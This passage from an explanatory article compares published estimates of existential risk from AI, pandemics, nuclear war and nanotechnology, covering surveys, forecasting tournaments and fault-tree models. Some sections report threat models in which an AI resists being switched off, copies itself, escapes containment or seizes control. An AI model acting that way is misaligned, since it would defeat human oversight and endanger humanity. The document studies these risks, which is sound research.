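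| Nuclear war | 5% | 0.005% |

Pamlin and Armstrong explicitly assume the all-or-nothing view of AI. They write that extremely intelligent AI is a unique risk "in that extinction is more likely than lesser impacts", and they give the same probability range for reaching the threshold and for having an infinite impact. By their figures, about one in 100 synthetic-biology disasters that reached the threshold would go on to have an infinite impact, compared with about one in 1,000 nuclear wars. The ranking again changes with severity, since nuclear war is five times as likely as synthetic biology to reach the threshold but half as likely to have an infinite impact.

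The range for AI is so wide that it is hardly an estimate. Within it, AI could be by far the largest risk on the list or no risk at all. Pamlin and Armstrong assembled what they call "placeholder estimates" from existing ones to encourage better work. They graded the evidence by how well scientists understand the chain of events, how much data exists, and whether the figures come from calculation or from experts' best guesses. Even so, the difference between 0.8% for nanotechnology and 1% for synthetic biology suggests a precision the estimates didn't have.

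The 2015 estimate for an infinite impact from nanotechnology is one five-hundredth of the 5% that the Oxford respondents gave for extinction by nanotechnology weapons. Infinite impact is the broader category, so the 2015 figure should have been higher. The two studies used such different methods that the difference between their figures cannot show how much opinion changed.

### Ord's estimates

Ord estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe within 100 years at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. His total for all causes is about 1 in 6. McAleese used some of these estimates to compare the risks of waiting for AGI.

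Nanotechnology has no row of its own in Ord's table. According to *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a 2020 commentary, it is grouped with lasting dystopias, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments as "other anthropogenic risks". The group has a combined chance of 1 in 50, so nanotechnology can account for at most 2%. If the five shared the risk equally, each would have about 0.4%, four times Ord's figure for nuclear war. The lack of a separate row therefore does not mean that Ord thought nanotechnology negligible.

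Ord warns that each estimate "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". This would put AI at 3.3% to 30% and engineered pandemics at 1.1% to 10%. These ranges overlap, so engineered pandemics could be the greater danger. Nuclear war, at 0.03% to 0.3%, stays below both. The commentary argues that a factor of three is surprisingly narrow for such a subject, and that estimates could still be wrong by a factor of ten or more after years of research.

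It is also unclear what the 1 in 10 covers. Ord focuses on an AI system that seizes control of the future, but he also mentions deliberate misuse and people gradually handing power to machines. If the figure excludes these, his total for AI should be higher than 10%. A pandemic that terrorists engineered with an AI system's help could arguably count under either AI or engineered pandemics.

Critics have mostly found Ord's figures too high. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), ÓhÉigeartaigh's peer-reviewed survey of the literature, cites objections to Ord's numbers for climate change and engineered pandemics, as well as an earlier study that judged full extinction by a biological weapon to be extremely unlikely, though not impossible. James Fodor's essay *Critical review of The Precipice* disputes Ord's claim that this century is a time of unprecedented existential risk. In Hadshar's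 comparison of published forecasts, Fodor's figure for AI is 0.0005%, one twenty-thousandth of Ord's.

*The Precipice Revisited*, the text of a talk Ord gave in February 2024, revisits his estimates but gives no new numbers. Ord says that none of the risks has changed much relative to how coarsely he rounded them. He thinks the risk from climate change has fallen, because the highest emissions path now looks unrealistic and scientists have narrowed their estimates of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. He thinks the risk of nuclear war has risen since Russia invaded Ukraine. For pandemics, he sees changes in both directions. Researchers developed several COVID-19 vaccines within a year, when experts had expected at least two, but scientists still make pathogens deadlier in the laboratory to study them, and language models might help people who want to cause a pandemic.

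His view of AI is also mixed. In 2020 he was thinking of systems that learn to win games by outmaneuvering an opponent. He finds language models somewhat reassuring because they are not inherently agents and they learn a great deal about human values from human writing, but he worries about the race among large companies. He also suggested that language models might level off near human ability because they learn from human writing, though the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026 counts against that. Nanotechnology was not among the four risks he discussed.

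### Similar totals, different parts

ÓhÉigeartaigh points out that Ord's total of about 17% is close to the 19% from the Oxford survey. The estimates for particular technologies differ much more.

| | Oxford survey, 2008 | Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015 | Ord, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Extinction | Extinction, or collapse with no recovery | Permanent loss of humanity's potential |
| Period | To 2100 | 100 years | 100 years |
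| AI | 5% | 0–10% | 10% |
| Engineered pathogens | 2% | 0.01% | 3.3% |
| Nanotechnology | 5% (weapons), 0.5% (accident) | 0.01% | Part of a 2% group |
| Nuclear war | 1% | 0.005% | 0.1% |

For engineered pathogens, the highest estimate is more than 300 times the lowest. Different definitions can explain only part of this gap. Ord's definition is the broadest, since it includes permanent dictatorship, yet his estimate for nuclear war is a tenth of the 2008 estimate, which covers only extinction.

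The three estimates agree more on the order of the risks than on their probabilities. All three rank engineered pathogens above nuclear war, and AI comes first or joint first unless its true probability lies near the bottom of Pamlin and Armstrong's range. But the estimates are not independent. Bostrom, Sandberg, Ord and Armstrong all worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Pamlin and Armstrong thank Bostrom, Sandberg and Ord for their help, along with Drexler and ÓhÉigeartaigh. The agreement may partly reflect views this group of colleagues had formed together.

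### Surveys about extinction from AI alone

Respondents to Müller and Bostrom's 2012–13 survey saw about a one in three chance that high-level machine intelligence would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. Many outcomes could be bad without threatening extinction, so this figure does not belong in the same table as the others.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. One version of its question about existential risk asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered this version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers.

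The answers depend a good deal on how the question is worded. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the version, gave at least a 10% probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment. In the version where 51.4% did so, the median must have been at least 10%, at least twice the 5% reported in headlines. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticizes those headlines, which announced a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. But the question also covered permanent disempowerment, which billions of people might survive, and it set no deadline.

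The results depend even more on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* put nearly the same question to the audience of an event on the subject at Harvard University. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% band, roughly ten times the researchers' median. The difference in the question and advances in AI between the surveys may explain some of the gap, but much of it probably comes from who chooses to attend such an event. A comment on another poll, *Existential risk from AI survey results*, notes that the poll's figures were well above those of three earlier anonymous surveys, including the Oxford one. Grace and colleagues tried to measure this kind of bias by checking whether some groups of researchers were more likely than others to respond.

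AI Impacts, which runs the survey, repeated it in 2024. In October 2025 its *FAQ* still described the results as "coming soon", and studies from 2026 still use the 2023 figures for comparison. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey of AI researchers, in which more than half favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. A researcher could hold that policy view whether they put the chance of extinction at 1% or 50%. In September 2026 a senior researcher at Anthropic gave a personal estimate of more than 10% for the chance that AI "could kill all humans", according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*.

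The researchers' 5% equals the Oxford survey's figure for AI, but it cannot be used to rank AI against other risks because the researchers were asked only about AI. They might have given pathogens 1% or 20%. A ranking requires the same people to estimate every risk, as in the Oxford survey and a 2022 forecasting tournament, where superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%.

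### What the numbers rest on

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 numerical claims about 13 kinds of existential hazard. Every source that discussed AI relied at least partly on somebody's subjective opinion. For asteroids and pandemics, researchers could also use past events or established scientific models. Beard and colleagues rated ten methods on four criteria, including these four methods:

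| Method | Rigor | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's judgment | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Averaging a survey | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Simple models based on past data | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Structured discussion among experts | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |

Ord's estimates are one person's judgment, while the Oxford survey and the polls of AI researchers average their respondents' answers. Pamlin and Armstrong chose their risks in structured workshops, but Beard and colleagues complain that the pair had no transparent method for estimating the probabilities.

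The low rating for simple models suggests that figures for biological risk are not necessarily sounder than figures for AI. Two research groups used the same model to estimate the chance that influenza research would start a pandemic, multiplying the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that the infection escapes and spreads. Their estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million.

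Averaging improves on individual guesses when people's errors are independent and cancel out. Beard and colleagues doubt that this holds for surveys at conferences, where participants have just spent days listening to one another. Even anonymous online surveys may not solve the problem in a field where most people know each other's work. Published numbers can also pull later guesses toward them. Someone who has read Ord's 10% estimate for AI has to make an effort not to start from it.

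*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered Grace's question. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than among human experts. But the models were trained on much of the same text, including years of discussion of figures such as Ord's, so their agreement may be weak evidence that the estimate is accurate.

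Lack of feedback is harder to fix. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained, and after a few hundred such forecasts can see whether it rained about 70% of the time. Nobody can check forecasts of extinction this way. Good results on short-range questions are a poor substitute, since Beard and colleagues report that superforecasters' accuracy falls significantly when they forecast more than a year ahead. A few hours of training can at least teach most people to express their uncertainty reliably, but few people who publish estimates mention having had any.

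Beard and colleagues recommend the Delphi technique, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Experts first answer the questions separately. A facilitator then sends everyone an anonymous summary of their answers and reasons, and asks people with extreme answers to justify them. The experts revise their figures, sometimes over several more rounds. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) also strongly recommends the technique to AI developers. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous participant to sway the rest, but some may still move toward the majority just to avoid standing out, and Delphi cannot supply the missing feedback.

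Discussion can produce estimates that a questionnaire would miss. Beard and colleagues describe how David Manheim asked infectious disease specialists about a natural outbreak that kills a billion people. At first they disputed that it could ever happen. Manheim then asked what properties such a disease would need, and by the end only one specialist still called it impossible. On a form like Oxford's, many of them might have left the question blank, and the results would have omitted their views.

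Baum replied to the review in the same year. In GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, a summary for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which he directs, he argues that nobody can estimate the probability of an existential catastrophe without also studying severity. For a single kind of event, the relationship is

P(existential catastrophe) = P(event) × P(severity passes the threshold | event)

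Beard and colleagues had set their threshold for existential catastrophe at the collapse of civilization. Baum objects that most of the studies they reviewed do not give the probability of such a catastrophe, because they estimate only the chance of an initial event, such as a nuclear war. They leave out the chance that the event would lead to an existential catastrophe, and estimating that requires research on what happens to the survivors. The extinction shares from the Oxford survey are rough guesses at a similar probability, the chance of extinction given a billion deaths. Treating AI as all or nothing amounts to setting this kind of probability at 100% without doing the research.

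Baum also noticed that the methods rated highest for quality were the hardest to use. Beard, Rowe and Fox, in *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020), accepted the trade-off but argued that the field could easily improve both quality and ease of use. They had already pointed out that explaining one's reasoning and stating one's uncertainty take very little effort. In their view, researchers mostly avoid doing so to protect their reputations, since admitting doubts makes a number look less authoritative.

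Baum also advises quantifying risks only when a decision depends on the numbers. A measure that reduces a risk and has no drawbacks is worth taking whether the risk is 3% or 0.01%. Background checks for staff in the most dangerous laboratories are close to such a measure. Decisions about delaying AGI do need numbers, because they depend on how the risk from AI compares with the others. McAleese's finding that AI carries about as much risk as all the other technological steps combined is based on Ord's figures. If Ord's estimate for AI alone is off by a factor of three in either direction, AI could be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.6 times as dangerous as the rest combined.

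## A forecasting tournament on AI, nuclear and biological risk

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which now runs the LEAP panel, tried to get better estimates than a conference questionnaire can give. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October, experts and superforecasters estimated the same risks and could win money for accurate predictions and persuasive reasoning. They argued about the risks for months, but very few changed their minds.

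### How the tournament worked

The tournament had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to Williams in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*. Hadshar reverses these numbers but also reports answers on AI from 88 superforecasters, so Williams must be right. The superforecasters earned the label in a 2015 study or through top results in later tournaments. The institute found its experts by advertising and by approaching university departments, research labs and organizations that work on existential risk. About 30 experts specialized in AI and 14 in biological risk.

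The experts were an unrepresentative sample of their fields. According to the full report, as quoted in a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Worry about AI is common among effective altruists.

Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined online groups made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and later mixed teams where the two could debate. In the fourth stage, they looked at another team's reasoning and made their final forecasts. Each team summarized the best arguments for its median forecast, the arguments for higher and lower figures, and its remaining disagreements. There were 59 questions, and according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants typically spent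 dozens of hours on them.

### Scoring answers that nobody can check

Forecasts made in 2022 about 2100 can't be checked in time to pay forecasters for accuracy, so the institute used reciprocal scoring for every date after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. They scored higher the closer those predictions were to what the others actually forecast.

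Suppose a participant thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction by 2100, but expects the typical expert to say 4% and the typical superforecaster 1%. If the actual medians are 3% for experts and 0.38% for superforecasters, the score depends on how close the participant's two guesses are to those medians. The participant's own 10% forecast doesn't affect the score, so moving it closer to other people's forecasts earns no reward.

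People who judge other forecasters well may also forecast events well. Some evidence supports this for short-range questions, but none does yet for long-range ones. The question matters here because the people who scored best at judging other forecasters gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The top fifth of AI experts, who were only five people, put it at 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts.

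The superforecasters' greater accuracy at predicting other participants' forecasts is a poor reason to prefer the lower figures. Hadshar reports that they did better only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. Superforecasters and experts were about equally good at predicting experts. People also tend to assume that others think as they do, which helps anyone whose views are close to the median, whether or not the median is right. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal paper on the tournament, that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were.

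### The estimates for 2100

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. The table gives each group's median.

| Risk by 2100 | Who answered | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction ÷ catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
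| Natural pathogens | Superforecasters | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |
| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Any cause | Superforecasters | 9% | 1% | 11% |
| AI | AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Engineered pathogens | Biological risk experts | 3% | 1% | 33% |
| Any cause | Experts | 20% | 6% | 30% |

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. By these estimates, which risk to address first depends on whether the main concern is mass casualties or the survival of the species.

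In the 2008 Oxford survey, the medians suggested that any AI disaster that killed a billion people would kill everyone. The superforecasters' figure was much lower, at 18%, but it was still about ten times their figure for nuclear weapons, so they saw an AI disaster as unusually likely to lead to extinction. The biological risk experts took a similar view of engineered pathogens, with a ratio of one in three. However, only seven of them answered, so each median is a single person's answer.

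The groups also differed on when AI might cause extinction. Superforecasters put the probability of this happening by 2050 at 0.03%, which leaves more than nine-tenths of their estimated risk for the second half of the century. AI experts put it at 1.1%, over a third of their total for the century.

The pathogen figures for catastrophe and extinction are weaker than the others because they come from a separate survey, in which participants did not give reasons for their answers. The institute's funders worried that a written debate on how to kill everyone with a virus might produce information hazards, meaning knowledge that could help someone do harm. Participants took the survey once before the tournament and once after, and the table shows the later answers. Between the two surveys, superforecasters cut their estimate of the risk of extinction from engineered pathogens roughly tenfold,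 while the experts raised theirs slightly.

Forecasters in the main tournament did estimate the probability of a pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period. For an engineered pathogen, superforecasters put it at 4% and biological risk experts at 10.25%. The superforecasters' estimate falls by a factor of five when the threshold rises from 1% to 10% of humanity, and by another factor of 80 when it rises from 10% to extinction.

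The institute's published tables have no row for nanotechnology. The superforecasters' median extinction risks for AI, nuclear weapons and pathogens add up to about 0.47%, less than half of the 1% they gave for all causes. The difference could include risk from nanotechnology, but it isn't an estimate of the risk from other causes, because the medians for separate causes need not add up to the median for all causes. The teams did mention nanomachines in their arguments, as one of the means an advanced AI might use to kill people.

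### The arguments about AI

Skeptics argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult to organize. Millions of people live in remote places, and an AI would have little reason to make the effort to reach them. People would also defend themselves, possibly with AI's help. Worried forecasters replied that an AI could choose among many methods, including biological weapons, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains, and might need to succeed only once.

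The point about remote people is a good reason to doubt that AI would cause extinction, but not that it would cause a catastrophe, since an AI could kill billions without harming anyone in a distant village. This fits the superforecasters' estimates, in which fewer than one in five AI catastrophes leads to extinction.

Other skeptics said that AI would have no ill will toward people, or would look for resources in space. This is less convincing, because the main arguments that AI is dangerous don't depend on ill will. An AI might act first to stop people from switching it off, use up resources that people need, or cool the planet to suit its machinery. Teams also disagreed about whether people would keep AI away from critical systems because it was risky or let it run them because it was efficient.

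Some skeptics doubted that AI would advance far enough this century. They noted that earlier forecasts of advanced AI had a poor record and that progress might need new breakthroughs. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labor, or that transforms the world as much as such AI would.

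| Median probability | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100 if AGI exists by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200 if AGI exists by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The first row differs from the main results because it includes only people who answered the later survey. There, the experts' figure is about nine times the superforecasters'. The ratio falls to six when forecasters assume that AGI exists, and to a little over two when they also consider another century. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about how long AGI would take to cause extinction, though the conditional questions didn't say that AI had to be the cause.

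### The arguments about pathogens

For natural pathogens, the teams could start from the historical record. They usually estimated a 0.3% to 0.35% yearly chance of a disease that kills more than 1% of humanity within five years, or 20% to 24% by 2100. The superforecasters' median was lower, at 3.63%, because most forecasters expected vaccines, antibiotics and disease surveillance to prevent a repeat of the worst epidemics.

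History gave forecasters less guidance on biological weapons, and they disagreed over whether to count only successful attacks or failed attempts as well. Many doubted that states would want such weapons, because they are hard to aim and costly to develop. Others replied that a country without nuclear weapons might want biological ones as a deterrent, and that an attacker could immunize its own population first. Most teams expected technology to make dangerous pathogens easier to create, but they disagreed about how hard it would be to make one both deadly and contagious enough.

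The experts' answers are hard to reconcile. Their median forecast was that no biological attacks would kill at least 100,000 people by 2050, which was lower than the superforecasters' median, and they also expected slightly fewer deadly laboratory escapes. Yet they thought extinction from an engineered pathogen was 100 times as likely as the superforecasters did. They may have expected the danger to come after 2050. Williams suggests that they may have been thinking of a route the questions left out, such as an AI that releases a pathogen, or that one of the groups had not connected its overall estimate to its estimates of particular routes.

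### Why so few people changed their minds

Months of argument did not bring the two sides closer, as they should have if each side had weighed the other's evidence impartially. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on distant questions, where no result was likely to embarrass them. This explanation fits the forecasts of the people most worried about AI, which were extreme for the long run but not for the short run.

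The format may also be to blame. Commenters on the institute's announcement, several of whom had taken part, describe slow exchanges in comment threads with a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. One commenter often waited more than a week for a reply and had forgotten the subject by then. Another cites dropout rates of 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. In *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster more worried about AI than most. McCluskey noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the experts he met, and thought the organizers had spread the debate over too many questions. He did make some progress with a participant who doubted that an AI could ever understand causes.

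Some of the disagreement may have had little to do with AI. Participants who gave high risks for AI also tended to give high risks for pathogens and nuclear weapons, which suggests that people differ in how dangerous they think the world is, or in how they use small numbers. The second problem appeared when the institute surveyed the public. People who answered in odds, such as one in a million, gave extinction risks about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute expected a weaker effect among tournament participants, but nobody tested this, and several figures in the table are small enough for the effect to matter.

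The two sides agreed more about how to allocate money and researchers. The institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce different risks, how they would assign 100 new researchers, and how they would spend $50 billion if nobody were spending anything yet. Both groups gave AI the largest share on all three questions, but when superforecasters answered the third again after the tournament, they put nuclear risk first. Hadshar suggests that superforecasters thought AI was underfunded at the time, even though they would spend more on nuclear risk if starting from nothing.

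### The search for cruxes

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute followed up with a smaller project on AI risk alone. It recruited 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

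The worried group's estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

The main task was to find cruxes, questions that events would answer by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. A useful crux has to be uncertain, and the answer has to make a difference. The institute illustrates this with a skeptic who puts the risk at 1% and gives a crux a 20% chance of coming true. If it does, the skeptic's estimate rises to 3.37%, and if it doesn't, the estimate falls to 0.41%. The present estimate has to equal the average of the two, weighted by their chances:

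0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% ≈ 1%

This skeptic would stay far below 20% even after the alarming answer. The best crux the groups found was whether METR or a similar organization would conclude by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. A typical pair of opponents were 22.7 percentage points apart, and the institute expected the answer to narrow that gap by only about 1.2 points, or 5%.

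The worried group and the skeptics both gave about a 90% chance that, by 2100, AI would outperform people in more than 95% of the kinds of mental work that matter to the economy. But the worried group expected AI to replace humanity as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the skeptics expected this in 2450. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the skeptics a 30% chance, that over the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, a halving of the population or widespread misery.

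These views came partly from different starting assumptions. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group thought of how large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived. The skeptics also distrusted long theoretical arguments and wanted to see dangerous abilities demonstrated. This standard is reasonable for most technologies, but it gives little warning if the first clear demonstration causes the disaster.

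### Checking the short-range forecasts

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers (the total is larger than 59 presumably because many questions covered several dates). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with what happened. The table shows the probability each group gave to four AI results that occurred.

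| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters by more than experts, and both overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Experts also expected machines to remove about 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually did, and superforecasters expected about 32 times as much. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, which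 made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology.

The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both did far better than members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple rules, predicting no change or extending the current trend.

The results on the four AI benchmarks are a good reason to prefer the experts' views on how fast AI will progress. Whatever made the models better at one benchmark probably made them better at the others, so the results are not independent, but Todd found the same pattern in more recent forecasts. The benchmark results are much weaker evidence about extinction. When superforecasters assumed AGI by 2070, their estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose only to 1%, so correcting their timelines would still leave their estimate well below that of the AI experts.

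The institute also found correlations close to zero between forecasters' short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk. A good short-range record therefore doesn't support the superforecasters' low estimates, nor do their mistakes about benchmarks show that the high estimates are right.

Survival to 2100 would not decide the matter either. Someone who puts extinction from AI at 0.38% expects humanity to escape it with a probability of 99.62%, and someone who says 3% expects this with a probability of 97%. The evidence from surviving would favor the first person by a factor of

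0.9962 / 0.97 ≈ 1.03

which is almost no evidence at all. The 2030 questions should be more useful, including one on whether Bostrom will by then have said that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that 1% and experts 9%.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* treats the tournament's forecasts as the "gold standard" for biological catastrophes, but acknowledges that they may be wrong. Alexander, who had put the risk of extinction from AI at 33%, felt he should defer to so many careful people, but lowered his estimate only to 20–25%. He pointed out that the participants had refused to defer to one another.

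### New forecasts in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute has since put similar questions to its LEAP panel. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which experts estimated the chance that AI would cause the death of more than 10% of humanity under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

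| AI catastrophe, median expert | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Without either assumption, the median expert gave 5% by 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). AI experts gave 12% in 2022, but the two panels had different members, so the lower figure doesn't show that experts have become less worried. The 2022 panel had about 30 people, including some the institute had recruited because they studied existential risk, whereas LEAP is much larger.

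Superforecasters used to expect slower AI progress than experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters on the LEAP panel now expect AGI slightly earlier than the experts do, and that they raised their forecast of AI's effect on society by about twice as much as the experts did between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026. They also put the probability of an AI accident or attack by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage at 70%, compared with the experts' 62%.

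The institute now also asks AI models for forecasts. In September 2026 the median forecast of four leading models was a 12.3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 19% chance of a catastrophe from any cause. The LEAP experts had given 5% and 10%. In July an AI model had matched superforecasters on the institute's own test of ordinary forecasting questions. Nobody yet knows how far that skill carries over to other kinds of question, as Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, and the same doubt has always applied to the superforecasters.

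LEAP had no separate questions about nuclear weapons and pathogens, so it cannot be used to update the 2022 ranking. It did include a question about the risk of a catastrophe from any cause. The institute calculated AI's share of that risk for each respondent, which avoids the problem of dividing one median by another. The median expert attributed about 30% of the total risk to AI if progress is slow and 67% if it is rapid. Some of those who gave AI a large share argued that AI is becoming involved in every route to catastrophe, so a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Other respondents still saw large dangers unrelated to AI.

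## Scenario analyses and assessments for governments

Participants in the 2022 tournament discussed many ways AI might kill people, but each had to reduce them to a single number. Safety engineers usually list the steps separately: what would have to go wrong for a reactor to melt down, in what combination, and which safeguard could interrupt it. Some researchers have done the same for superintelligence, and governments have commissioned assessments that describe how catastrophes could happen but don't always estimate how likely they are.

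### Working backward from a catastrophe

In a fault tree, the disaster goes at the top and the conditions that would bring it about go beneath it. An AND gate joins conditions that must all hold. An OR gate joins alternatives, any one of which is enough. If the conditions are independent and have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the two gates work like this:

AND: p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

OR: 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

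If three independent conditions each have a 10% probability, there is a 0.1% chance that all of them hold and a 27% chance that at least one does. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) also describes the event tree, which runs forward from an initial failure, such as a reactor losing coolant, and branches wherever a safety system might work or fail.

In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, Barrett and Baum (2016) drew a fault tree of how a superintelligence could seize control from humanity and then cause a global catastrophe. They assume the superintelligence develops from a "seed AI", a system that can repeatedly improve itself. The catastrophe occurs only if six conditions all hold, and the model includes safeguards that act on three of them.

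| Condition | Safeguards in the model |
|---|---|
| Self-improvement can lead to superintelligence | None |
| Somebody creates a seed AI | Boards that review risky research |
| Containment fails | Review boards, limits built into the AI, other AIs that restrain it, enhanced human abilities |
| Human attempts to make its goals safe fail | Encouragement of safety research |
| The AI does not make its own goals safe | None |
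| Nothing deters the AI from acting on unsafe goals | None |

Preventing any one of the six would prevent the catastrophe. The alternatives are lower down the tree. Someone might create a seed AI by building an AGI, by building a program that is poor at most things but excellent at AI research, or by imitating part of the human brain. Banning one of these would leave the others open. Another possibility is to copy a whole brain into a computer, which requires scanning it, translating the scan into a digital model and running the model. Failure at any of those steps would close that route but not the others.

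Barrett and Baum give no probabilities because they thought many of the values too uncertain. The catastrophe requires all six conditions, which makes it less likely, but how much less depends on their probabilities. If the conditions were independent and each had a probability of 50%, the catastrophe would have a probability of 1.6%. At 90% each, it would be 53%. But the conditions are unlikely to be independent, since developers careless enough to neglect containment would probably neglect the system's goals too. Each estimate therefore has to assume that the conditions already considered hold. Bostrom argues that nobody could deter a superintelligence that had gained a decisive advantage, which would put the probability of the last condition close to 100%.

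The gates themselves can be uncertain. Barrett and Baum list several measures that developers could build into a seed AI before launch, including safe goals, goals that don't change as the system improves, and openness to correction. They do not know whether developers would need only one of these or all of them, so they label the gate "AND/OR?". Suppose there are four measures, each with an independent 20% chance of failing. If any one is enough, safety fails only when all four do, which has a 0.16% probability. If all four are necessary, the probability is 59%. Better data on each measure's reliability would not settle which case applies.

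Their description of containment has a similar problem, apparently by mistake. They first write that containment fails if limits on self-improvement fail *or* if people cannot contain the resulting superintelligence. They then say that both must fail, which makes more sense because a superintelligence that stays contained has not taken over. If each defense has an independent 30% chance of failing, the chance that containment fails is 51% under the first wording and 9% under the second.

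The tree is also relevant to the arguments about timing, because an earlier seed AI would run on slower computers and might improve itself gradually enough for people to intervene. An earlier date could make containment less likely to fail, even though it leaves less time for safety research.

Barrett had previously used the same technique, with Baum and another colleague, to study accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia. In principle, analysts could therefore compare trees for different dangers branch by branch. False alarms in early-warning systems provide some data for the nuclear tree, but nobody has observed a superintelligence escaping containment. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* argues more broadly that analyses of catastrophic AI risk turn abstract worries into specific pathways but don't easily help officials decide which precaution should come first or how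 much risk to accept.

### Advice to the British government

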